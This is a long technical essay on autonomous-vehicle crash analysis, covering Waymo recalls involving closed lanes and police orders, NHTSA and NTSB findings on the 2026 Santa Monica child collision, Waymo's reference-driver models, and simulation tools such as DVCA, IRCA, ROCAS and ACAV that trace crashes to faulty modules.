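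Other tests cover the choice of manoeuvre. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments of situations that each occur in less than 0.03 per cent of driving, with construction zones as one category. A system receives the camera images and a general direction, such as "turn left", and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Its score depends on how close that path is to ones that human raters preferred, rather than simply to the recorded driver's path, because a rare scene may have several good solutions.

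Rowe and colleagues report in *Poutine* (2025) that an early version of their model scored 8.12 out of 10 on Waymo's validation scenes, nearly matching the score for the paths the recorded cars took. The final version won Waymo's 2025 competition with a score of 7.99 on the test scenes.

But these scores are a poor measure of causal confusion. The recording doesn't change in response to the path the system proposes, so the system's mistakes never affect what it sees next. De Haan and colleagues' brake-light network would do well on this kind of test, because in recordings the light comes on at the right time. An average across thousands of scenes can also hide complete failure on one layout, and the dates of Waymo's entries suggest a few layouts may account for most of them.

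A more useful test would simulate the same freeway twice, once with an empty open lane and once with an empty lane closed off by cones. The simulated car would drive through both versions, and its actions would affect what happened next. A car that enters the lane in both versions is either not recognising the closure or not giving it enough weight, and the altered scenes in the earlier table could show which.

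An ADS might also be able to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on the same driving data and treated disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. Their planner then chose a path that every network rated as acceptable. Waymo's June rule that a car should slow down when it may be in a construction zone follows a similar principle. The method helps less against goal misgeneralisation, because networks that learned the same stand-in from the same data could all favour the empty lane.

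### When a person directs the traffic

The car that tried to pass the patrol vehicles on 6 November had encountered a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them, often by weaving across the road with their lights on. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the officers were slowing traffic so that debris could be cleared from Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and that they had to block the Waymo car with their vehicles. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break but staying behind the police anyway. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. An ADS might detect a patrol car but represent it only as a slow vehicle to overtake, without representing the order to stay back.

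Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, also concerns orders from people, and this one followed a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

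The sensors could not detect the officer at that moment, but sensing was not the only problem, because the car had already received and obeyed the officer's instruction. A human driver would assume that the instruction still applied. If the ADS dropped it when the officer disappeared, its description of the scene was wrong, much as Uber's software lost its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. If the ADS kept the instruction but gave priority to an apparently clear intersection, the fault was in its objective.

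The car may also have followed a stand-in for the intended rule, such as "stop while an officer is signalling" instead of "stop until an officer lets you go". The two rules produce the same behaviour as long as the officer stays in view. Engineers could test this by replaying the scene twice, first with the officer visible throughout, then with the officer hidden but the instruction kept in the car's description of the scene. If the car waits both times, the problem was that it lost the instruction.

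Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times. The attempt to pass the patrol cars happened the same day. The update dealt with intersections, so the freeway incident is not evidence that it failed.

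## The Waymo crash with a child in Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had run out from behind a stopped SUV that hid her until just before the impact, so even perfect perception would have given the ADS little time to react. Waymo says its car did better than an attentive human driver would have. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

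### A queue outside a school

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h), past five vehicles queueing at the junction in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went towards the front of that vehicle and hurried across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

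In the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA writes that she ran "from behind a double parked SUV" towards the school. This fits the NTSB's account of her path, since the Suburban she passed behind is an SUV. But the NTSB, which had video from the school and from the Waymo car, describes the vehicles as queueing at a stop sign and the child as getting out of one of them. A queue would make the danger easier to foresee, because one beside a school at 8:30 am probably has children in it. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

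The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before the crash. This is plausible but unproven, because the NTSB has not published the car's speed at the end of the zone. The car could have obeyed the lower limit and left the zone at exactly 15 mph. Accelerating gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would then have reached 17 mph in a little over 4 metres. The remaining 8 metres are just enough for half a second's delay and hard braking to 6 mph.

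After the impact the car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to the stay-still rule that Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January. It is also examining what the car did after the impact. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and what caused the incident. By August the public file included Waymo's reply, but with the answers blanked out. In September the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

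### Six miles per hour or fourteen

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph, so the difference could matter a great deal to a child. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) places the claim in the wider debate over whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

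Waymo didn't name the model in its statement, but it is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which Waymo has used for several years. NIEON is a reference driver, a model of a human driver that engineers use to estimate what a person would have done in the same situation. Exponent used published reaction times to make a similar comparison for the Cruise crash.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, first released in 2022 by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, explains how the company uses NIEON. Simpler models give every driver a fixed reaction time. Scanlon and colleagues object that people react faster when a danger develops faster, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. For example, a driver approaching a junction may see another car for several seconds before it becomes clear that the other car won't stop.

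NIEON starts the clock at the first surprise. The modelled driver begins with an expectation, for example that the lane ahead will stay clear. An analyst goes through the recording and, following written guidelines, marks two moments: T₁, when the first evidence against the expectation appears, and T₂, when that evidence has finished building up. The modelled driver then responds at

T₁ + f(T₂ − T₁),

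where f is a statistical model fitted to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. In Santa Monica, T₁ might be the moment when part of the girl came into view beyond the Suburban, and T₂ the moment when she was plainly running into the lane. The shorter the interval, the sooner the modelled driver reacts.

Once the modelled driver brakes, the deceleration increases at 30 metres per second cubed, reaching its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little under 0.3 seconds. Scanlon and colleagues took these figures from human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulate swerving to each side while braking, and exclude swerves that would leave the road or hit something beside it. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, notes that a Japanese reference driver brakes in much the same way, and that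 NIEON is unusual in also including steering.

By a rough calculation from these braking figures, the modelled driver had braked for only about 0.3 seconds before impact, slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph. Reacting a tenth of a second sooner would have reduced the impact speed to about 12 mph, and reacting a tenth of a second later would have raised it to about 16 mph. NIEON uses a single response time estimate for each situation, although attentive people vary by much more than a tenth of a second. A range of impact speeds would therefore have been more informative than Waymo's "approximately 14 mph".

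### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues tested the ADS against NIEON on real fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in Chandler, Arizona. This extended their earlier study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then replaced one driver in each suitable crash with a simulation of its ADS that included sensor noise and software delays.

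In 52 of the simulations, the ADS replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash. It avoided a crash in all 52, mostly by not doing what that driver had done. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end collisions that the car in front could not have avoided, which left 36.

The ADS avoided 20 of the 36 without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. Scanlon and colleagues call this *conflict avoidance*. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving, which they call *collision avoidance*, and only these 16 were used to compare the ADS with NIEON:

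| | ADS | NIEON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The ADS did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, the modelled driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. But the difference in collisions avoided comes from only two cases, both with vehicles turning left at junctions. Both the ADS and NIEON avoided all of the collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so the study contains no example of the advantage that Waymo claims for Santa Monica. Everyone on the team worked for Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues reported the same results in a version that SAE scheduled for publication in April 2026.

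For the comparison, Waymo's engineers let the ADS drive up to the moment of conflict and then hand the car to NIEON, so NIEON starts at the speed the ADS was driving. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that this tests only the emergency response, and that NIEON does not model how a person slows down where something blocks the view.

In one of the Chandler crashes, the ADS's choice of speed led to a worse result for NIEON, the model of an ideally attentive driver, than for the real one. The original human driver had been going slightly below the speed limit, while the ADS drove at the limit, and NIEON took over at that speed. NIEON did not brake in time and hit the other vehicle faster than the human had, with a slightly higher risk of serious injury.

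### Starting the replay a block earlier

Waymo has not published the details of its Santa Monica simulation. If it used NIEON in the usual way, the simulated "fully attentive human driver" was already doing 17 mph beside the queue when the girl appeared. That simulation would test how quickly the driver reacts. A replay that started when the car turned into 24th Street would also test what speed a human driver chooses with a school behind them and a line of vehicles hiding the far side of the road.

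A simple calculation shows how much the choice of speed matters. Suppose that the ADS takes half a second to begin braking and that the car then slows at a steady 7 metres per second squared. To hit the girl at 6 mph after approaching at 17 mph, it must have been about 7.4 metres from the point of impact when she appeared. For a human with the same brakes to hit her at 14 mph, the human's delay must have been about 0.8 seconds. We can then keep the 7.4 metres and both delays fixed and change only the approach speed:

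| Approach speed | ADS: distance needed to stop | ADS: outcome | Attentive human: distance needed to stop | Attentive human: outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 mph | 7.9 m | Hits her at 6 mph | 10.2 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | Stops 0.8 m short | 8.6 m | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | 5.3 m | Stops 2.1 m short | 7.1 m | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 10 mph | 3.7 m | Stops 3.7 m short | 5.0 m | Stops 2.4 m short |

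On these assumptions, a human driving at 13 mph would have stopped in time despite reacting more slowly than the ADS. Waymo's car would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

The result for the ADS at 15 mph depends very little on the assumed delay and deceleration. If a car brakes at a constant rate from speed v and reaches the girl at speed c, a car braking at the same rate from the same point, but starting at √(v² − c²), would just have stopped as it reached her. With v = 17 mph and c = 6 mph, that speed is 15.9 mph. A slower car also travels less far before it starts braking, so it has slightly more room to stop. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, and the delay and braking had been the same, the car would have stopped in time from any speed below about 16 mph.

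The distance is the weakest assumption. As with the Cruise crash, keeping it fixed ignores the chance that a slower car would have missed her just by arriving later. This was a real possibility, because she had already crossed most of the car's width when its right headlight hit her. A fuller replay would vary when she left the queue and count the collisions at each speed.

### A newer reference driver

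In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver", developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can model how a careful driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. If so, using ReD could allow the Santa Monica replay to start earlier.

ReD is based on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The paper's modelled driver repeatedly predicts where another vehicle might go and checks whether its own plan still works. Each sign of trouble adds to a running total of surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan, weighing the risk and severity of a collision against drawbacks such as lost speed, harsh braking and leaving the lane. Unlike NIEON, it can revise its plan several times during an emergency.

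The researchers compared the model with human data for three situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that turns right into the driver's path. They adjusted the settings by hand to fit the first two and kept the same settings for the third. In the third test, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator, which is a good result without further fitting. But at Santa Monica, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner would have cut the modelled human's impact speed by about 5 mph.

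None of the three tests involved a pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues say their model needs further work to represent how people perceive a pedestrian moving into the street ahead, and how they reason about several road users hidden behind obstacles. Both limitations apply to the Santa Monica crash. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can work on these gaps, but no one has yet shown that ReD can predict what speed a careful person would choose beside a queue of cars at a school.

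One of their experiments does help with the question of caution. The modelled driver normally assumes that others will follow the rules of the road until there is evidence against it. When the researchers removed this assumption in the third test, the modelled driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision. Human drivers often crashed in one version of that test. A reference driver's expectations can therefore matter as much as its reflexes. If it is modelled to expect children to stay on the pavement, it will react later to a girl running out than a careful person who has allowed for that possibility outside a school.

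### Was 17 mph too fast?

Waymo's car can reasonably be defended. It was driving 8 mph below the limit at the point of impact, and it lost most of its speed in the short distance it had. Many people would have been driving faster, and some would have been looking at their phones. NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions, since Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is as consistently attentive as their modelled driver. If Waymo's figures are right, the quick braking probably spared the girl a worse injury.

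But the 14 mph figure doesn't show whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, which is NHTSA's question. Waymo's method assumes that the human approaches at the same speed as the ADS, so the ADS would compare well by reacting faster even if both were going much too fast. If both had approached at 25 mph, they would have hit the girl much harder, and the comparison would still have favoured the ADS.

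Waymo's own results from Chandler are a good reason to care about the approach speed. Conflict avoidance prevented 20 crashes there, while reacting faster than NIEON prevented only two more.

Slowing down in Santa Monica would also have delayed the car very little, since driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes about nine seconds longer. A car that did this beside every row of parked vehicles would annoy passengers and tempt other drivers into risky overtaking, but a school queue lasts only a short time each day, in a place that Waymo can mark on its maps.

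For these reasons, 17 mph looks too fast for that stretch of road at that time, even though it was probably legal where the crash happened. The most likely fault is in the objective, because the planner had to weigh a few seconds' delay against the chance of a hidden child. A prediction failure is also possible. If the ADS gave almost no probability to a child running out of the queue, even a very heavy penalty for hitting one would not have slowed the car much. Its logs should show whether the blocked view, the children and the crossing guard affected its planned speed. Changing the planner's penalties in a replay would test this more directly.

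Waymo's comparison with a human driver could be improved without a new model by measuring how fast people drive past the queue on 24th Street on ordinary school mornings, then starting NIEON at those speeds instead of the ADS's speed. If most drivers pass at 20 mph, Waymo could make a stronger claim than it has to have done better than a person. If careful drivers pass at 12 mph, they would have stopped before reaching the child.

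## Finding the faulty module by replay, and sorting crashes from written reports

Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane cases remain partly unexplained because nobody outside the company can re-run its software with one part changed. Researchers can run such tests on other systems in simulation, and several groups have built tools that automate them. Most of these tools use Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, or Autoware, two open-source ADSs whose modules exchange messages many times a second.

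### Replacing one module at a time

In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) start by asking whether the car in the Tempe crash would have stopped if it had classified Elaine Herzberg correctly, or if it had predicted her path correctly. Their tool, DVCA ("driving violation cause analysis"), is designed to answer such questions about simulated crashes.

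DVCA replaces a module with an idealised substitute that outputs what the module should have output, because removing the module would leave the next one without input. The simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply perfect perception and prediction. It can also supply perfect localisation, meaning the car's own position on the map. It provides perfect control by moving the car exactly along the planned path.

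Nobody can supply a perfect planner in the same way, so DVCA tests the planner by making everything else perfect:

1. It replays the scene with perfect prediction, localisation and control. Perfect prediction already includes every object, so errors in perception no longer matter. If the car still crashes, DVCA names the planner.
2. If the car does not crash, DVCA restores the original modules and makes one of them perfect at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control, localisation. It names the first module whose replacement prevents the crash.
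3. It then looks for the message that developers should examine. For the planner, this is the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. For any other module, it is the last message at which perfect output would still have come in time.

Suppose the faulty module sent messages 1 to *n*. To find that last message, DVCA looks for the number *i* such that perfecting messages *i* to *n* prevents the crash, but perfecting only *i* + 1 to *n* does not. It halves the range with each replay, so a two-minute test with 1,200 messages needs about 11 replays. Two runs of the same scene never match exactly, so DVCA pairs messages from different runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

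Wan and colleagues searched 9,711 code changes for bugs that they could reproduce as driving violations. They reproduced six and took two more from earlier research. DVCA identified the right module and message for all eight. However, seven were in the planner, so a tool that always output "planning" would have identified the right module for those seven.

The faults the researchers planted are a better test. Their list has 39, across five modules and five kinds of collision, such as hitting a pedestrian or a parked car. DVCA identified the right module every time and the right message in all but one case. It took about three minutes for a planning fault and up to about 20 minutes for the others, whereas an experienced researcher might spend half a day or more on one recording.

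### Crashes with more than one faulty module

Each of these tests involved only one fault. In the earlier example, a woman steps off the kerb on a wet street and the car has 1.1 seconds to spare. If the detector and the planner each lose 0.6 seconds, the total delay is 1.2 seconds and the car hits her. It would have stopped if either module had been on time.

DVCA first makes everything except the planner perfect. The planner's 0.6-second delay is then the only one left, and the car stops, so DVCA rules out the planner. It then makes perception perfect, and the car stops again, so DVCA identifies perception as the faulty module. The planner's delay was just as necessary to the crash, but DVCA cannot report it.

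Other combinations lead to stranger results. The table applies DVCA's published steps to four of them:

| Faults | Does the car crash when all but the planner is perfect? | Module DVCA would name | What the answer misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector and planner each 0.6 seconds late | No | Perception | The planner's delay was equally necessary |
| Detector, forecast and planner each 0.6 seconds late | No | Prediction | Repairing the real prediction module would not prevent the crash |
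| Detector misses her, and the planner would have driven on anyway | Yes | Planning | The detector's miss |
| Detector misses her, and the control software brakes too weakly to stop | No | None | Both faults |

In the second row, the car still crashes with perfect perception because 1.2 seconds of delay remain. With perfect prediction, the car stops, because the substitute takes the woman's position directly from the simulator and so removes the detector's delay as well as the prediction module's. DVCA therefore identifies prediction as the faulty module. But if engineers repaired only the real prediction module, it would still have to wait for the late detector, and the car would hit her.

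The third row is the case in which Halpern's definition of causation identified the detector as the cause, because the planner never had the chance to ignore her. DVCA identifies the planner instead. That could help an engineer by exposing a fault that would have caused the next crash, but it is the wrong explanation of this one.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty module, and argue that two are unlikely. They cite a figure of one human takeover per 18,000 miles for Waymo test cars. They reason that if a given bug occurs less than once in 18,000 miles, two independent bugs would coincide less than once in 18,000², or 324 million, miles.

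This argument is weakest where it assumes that faults are independent. A person wearing a dark coat in the rain can delay both the detector and the forecast, and a bad planning rule is present on every mile, so it can combine with any other fault that occurs. The calculation also covers all driving, whereas an investigator only looks at crashes. If a car has several layers of protection, most single faults will cause no harm, so double faults will be more common in crashes than in driving overall.

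An independent test supports this concern. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran DVCA on simulated perception failures, each with two planted faults. DVCA named only one component per failure. That component was faulty 86 per cent of the time, so DVCA found only 43 per cent of all the faulty components. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers applied DVCA to the components of a perception system rather than to whole modules, but the limitation comes from its search procedure and would apply there too.

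### Tracing a fault through perception

Wang and colleagues built a tool, IRCA, for such cases. Autoware's perception system can have three branches: a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, a program that clusters nearby lidar points, and a camera detector. Later modules merge the branches' outputs and track the objects. IRCA looks for a causal path, a series of faulty modules that engineers would have to repair together.

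IRCA begins where two branches meet. It replaces the output of the shorter branch with the true list of objects and re-runs the system. If the merged output becomes correct, IRCA keeps the shorter branch and discards the other. Otherwise, it discards the shorter branch and continues with the rest.

IRCA then divides the remaining chain of modules in half and corrects the first half. If the failure persists, the second half has a fault. IRCA also checks the first half separately, using the output at the middle of the chain, because a fault further along could hide whether the first half is working. This check lets it find two faults where a simple search would stop at one.

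The researchers tested IRCA on seven groups of real faults that Autoware developers had reported, and on 12 groups of 100 scenes with planted faults. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of named modules that are faulty with the share of faulty modules that the tool names. IRCA averaged 95 per cent on the real faults and 89 per cent on pairs of planted faults, compared with 67 and 57 per cent for DVCA.

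The 95 per cent figure comes from comparing IRCA's answer with the correct path it most resembles. When the researchers averaged over all the correct paths instead, the score for the three-branch system fell from 97 to 65 per cent. This drop is expected because IRCA discards branches, so it finds one repair that works and can leave other faults in place.

In one real failure, the system did not detect a truck. The neural network in one branch missed it. In the other branch, the clustering program grouped the truck's lidar points wrongly, and another module had too low a maximum size for trucks. In such cases, repairing one branch can be enough for the system to detect the truck.

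Wang and colleagues set aside faults that cause a failure only in combination, saying they found none in their setting. This seems true only along a single branch. If repairing either branch would have restored the truck, the failure needed faults in both. Real crashes have the same pattern. In the Cruise crash, correcting either the side-impact error or the map label would apparently have prevented the dragging.

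The researchers also tried IRCA on a real car that had failed to detect a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. IRCA traced the failure along one path through two modules. The lidar network had missed the cone, and a validation module that removes doubtful detections would have discarded it even if the network had detected it. The system detected the cone once the outputs of both modules were corrected.

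IRCA can also show that the perception modules were not at fault. In simulation, a car got stuck at the foot of an uphill ramp, although its object-recognition output was correct. The fault was that the developers had also connected the planner to the unfiltered lidar points, which led it to treat the slope as an obstacle.

### Changing the scene and the settings

DVCA and IRCA both identify the faulty module. Feng and colleagues' tool, ROCAS, also looks for a faulty setting inside that module. ROCAS traced the emergency stop in a roundabout to a red truck and a braking threshold.

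In one group of simulated accidents, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo's prediction module was set to treat anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. ROCAS found two small changes that each prevented the collision: raising the other car's speed to 1.2 metres per second, or lowering the threshold to 0.5.

ROCAS first changes the speed, position or appearance of nearby objects until the accident disappears, keeping the changes as small as possible. This identifies the triggering object and produces an almost identical run without an accident. ROCAS then compares the messages from the two runs and finds the module whose output first diverged by more than the usual noise. Finally, it searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the accident. The car has to drive as before until shortly before the accident, because otherwise a setting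 that kept it parked would count as a solution.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and the comparison step cut the number to search by about 86 per cent. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, all with causes that earlier research had confirmed. In ten types, ROCAS found the setting known to have caused the accidents. In the other two, which covered seven accidents, there was no setting to find. For example, another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or rear, and Apollo had no function for getting out of the way. ROCAS can miss a cause of this kind because it searches only the settings that engineers have provided.

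Even when ROCAS succeeds, the setting it finds may not be the faulty part. In one type of accident, the research system LAV stopped because the shape of the road led it to respond to the wrong traffic light. ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, but this only hid the real error, which was reading the wrong light. With the new threshold, LAV would drive on even if it estimated an 85 per cent probability that it should brake for a red light.

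Feng and colleagues say a person still has to work out why a setting matters, and that ROCAS can help to tune settings but not to fix them. They tested the changed settings on 200 further runs, and the cars completed their trips more often than before. But those runs were slight variations on the original accidents, so they provide little evidence about how the cars would perform on other roads.

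ROCAS and DVCA both found what looks like the same bug, which is better evidence than either tool's score. Apollo stopped for two obstacles beside its path although it had room to pass. ROCAS traced this to a setting for how much sideways room the car must leave, and prevented the stop by lowering the setting from 0.6 to 0.2. DVCA identified a faulty planning message, and comparing the code used in failed and successful runs then narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, including the check that uses the same setting. Wan and colleagues concluded that the real fault was that the setting never adapted to the situation, which suggests that a smaller fixed value would be a poor repair.

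### Reading the recording without a replay

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses only the recording. The tool first divides it into 0.08-second frames and discards stretches where nothing relevant happens, such as driving on an empty road with no junction. On average this removed 62 per cent of the recording before the accident but kept 94 per cent of the frames that mattered. Keeping only the last eight seconds would have removed less of the recording and kept just 83 per cent of those frames.

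At each suspicious moment, ACAV then compares the ADS's forecast for another car with what that car did later in the recording. It plots the ADS's planned movement as a curve of distance against time and shows other road users as blocks on the same graph. If the curve crosses a block, the plan leads to a collision.

ACAV checks in order whether the ADS wrongly ignored the other car, forecast the wrong path, made a bad decision such as overtaking at a junction, or chose an unsafe speed. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV records the car as out of control.

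In one example, Apollo overtook a car at a junction and hit a second one. By the time it correctly forecast the second car's path, it was travelling at 39 kilometres per hour and was less than 14 metres away. Assuming a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, it would have needed nearly 15 metres to stop even if it had braked instantly. ACAV recorded the bad forecast, the overtaking and some skidding.

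Sun and colleagues ran ACAV on 110 simulated accidents and found at least one cause in 103 of them. They then planted eight kinds of fault in Apollo and collected another 1,206 accidents. ACAV was correct in 96 per cent of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86 per cent of those with a planning fault.

ACAV is closer to what an investigator can do with a real crash, because it needs only the recording, provided that includes the messages between modules. ACAV found fewer types of error in Autoware, whose messages lack some of the fields it uses.

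ACAV also provides weaker evidence of causation, because it does not re-run the scene to check whether an error shortly before a crash made a difference. When the researchers needed one main cause, they chose the error that lasted much longer than the others. That worked for planted faults, which often persist, but a brief error can be decisive. Cruise's software, for example, took only a moment to misidentify a frontal impact as a side impact.

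### Which obstacles were enough

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) identifies which obstacles on a simulated track led to a crash, but not which part of the software failed. This is more modest than the 2026 news about the research suggested. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash* announced a "responsibility-guided" search for the causes of crashes, and The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* described it as a way for companies to pinpoint what needs fixing.

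They define an explanation as a set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, where every obstacle in the set is needed. This is close to the NESS idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set. The car must also hit the same obstacle as in the original crash. Otherwise, removing one obstacle might cause a different crash further along the track, and the method would explain the wrong event.

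With *n* obstacles there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so testing them all takes 1,024 simulations for ten obstacles. The guided search tries to reach the answer sooner:

1. It ignores obstacles that the car's sensors never detected.
2. It removes random groups of obstacles and notes which removals prevent the crash. An obstacle's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest such group it belongs to. If removing it alone is enough, its responsibility is 1. If one other obstacle must go too, it is one half.
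3. It starts from an empty track and adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash happens again.
4. It tests every smaller combination of the obstacles it has added, to remove any that were not needed.

The researchers tested it on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulations, with the median number of obstacles in the explanation in brackets:

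| Obstacles on the track | Testing every set | Guided search, 200 random trials | Guided search, 100 random trials, without step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64 (2) | 237 (2) | 105 (5) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 342 (2.5) | 105 (5.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 335 (3) | 109 (9) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 399 (3) | 109 (9.5) |

King's says the algorithm needs "orders of magnitude less computational effort" than the baseline. The full search was about three times as fast as the baseline with 12 or 15 obstacles, but slower with six or nine. Only the version without the final step came close to the claim, with roughly a tenfold reduction, and its explanations contained about three times as many obstacles as necessary. The algorithm's advantage should grow on more crowded tracks, because each added obstacle doubles the number of possible sets.

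In a follow-up from the same group, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) move obstacles as well as removing them. If an obstacle has to move a distance *d* to prevent the crash, its responsibility is 1/(1 + *d*), so the obstacles that need the smallest shifts rank highest. When several obstacles move together, *d* measures the whole change.

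In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so the older method gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the three obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves. Across 1,500 failures in two simulators, the new ranking consistently found explanations with fewer simulations than the old one.

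Removing either of the other two obstacles in that crash prevented it, so both pass the but-for test. Yet the crash also happened with neither of them on the track. Presumably, removing one made the car take a different path past the rest, and removing everything but the final three brought it back to the original path. A but-for test and a search for a sufficient set can therefore give different answers about the same object, even in a simulation where everything is known.

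### When the driver is one network

The King's method treats the driving system as a black box, so it suits end-to-end systems. DVCA and IRCA cannot be used on a network that has no separate modules to replace. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS could find only the triggering object in an end-to-end system, not the module or setting.

Many of these networks use attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the input when the network combines information. Removing an object from the input and re-running the network directly tests whether that object caused a manoeuvre. A large attention weight on the object is not enough to show this, because the car might have done the same thing without it.

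For a collision, the test should compare the car's steering and braking, since removing the pedestrian always prevents the collision. Suppose a car hits a woman without slowing down, and drives exactly the same way when engineers delete her from the scene. The network's commands did not depend on her, which could be because it failed to recognise her or because it gave her too little weight.

Engineers could then leave her in place and make her easier to recognise, with a brighter coat or better light. If the car now brakes, it probably failed to recognise her before. If it does not brake for her in any version but does brake for a parked car in the same position, its learned priorities are the more likely explanation. This evidence is indirect, because a network may combine recognition and priority in a way that no test can fully separate.

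Removing objects is also easier in a simulator than in a real recording. An edited recording can contain smudges or missing shadows, and the network may respond to those rather than to the object's absence.

### Why real crashes are harder

These tools scored highly in tests on crashes whose causes researchers already knew. Wan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both acknowledge that their planted faults may not resemble real ones. Researchers usually plant one fault at a time, and they choose it because it causes a crash. The tests also include real bugs, but only those that researchers could understand and reproduce.

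After a real crash, somebody has to work out what the correct output would have been. This was possible in Tempe because the lidar recorded Herzberg's position for more than five seconds. In the Tesla crashes in glare and fog, the cameras may not have recorded the vehicle ahead.

Replay with a perfect substitute also cannot distinguish sensing failures from perception failures. DVCA's perfect perception comes from the simulator, not the sensors, so it can include a car that no camera could detect through fog. If the replay ends safely, DVCA attributes the crash to perception, even though no software could have detected the car from the sensor data. To separate the two, engineers would need a substitute limited to what the sensors recorded.

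In a replay of the Santa Monica crash, a substitute that knew the position of every object would include the girl hidden behind the Suburban. The car would brake early, and the replay would misleadingly suggest that its perception or prediction had failed. If the substitute included only visible objects, the car might still hit her, and DVCA would then attribute the crash to the planner. That result is more useful, because the planner had the car pass the queue at 17 mph, but DVCA would give the same result if no reasonable speed could have prevented the collision. Finding out whether a different speed would have helped would require re-running the crash with a changed planner.

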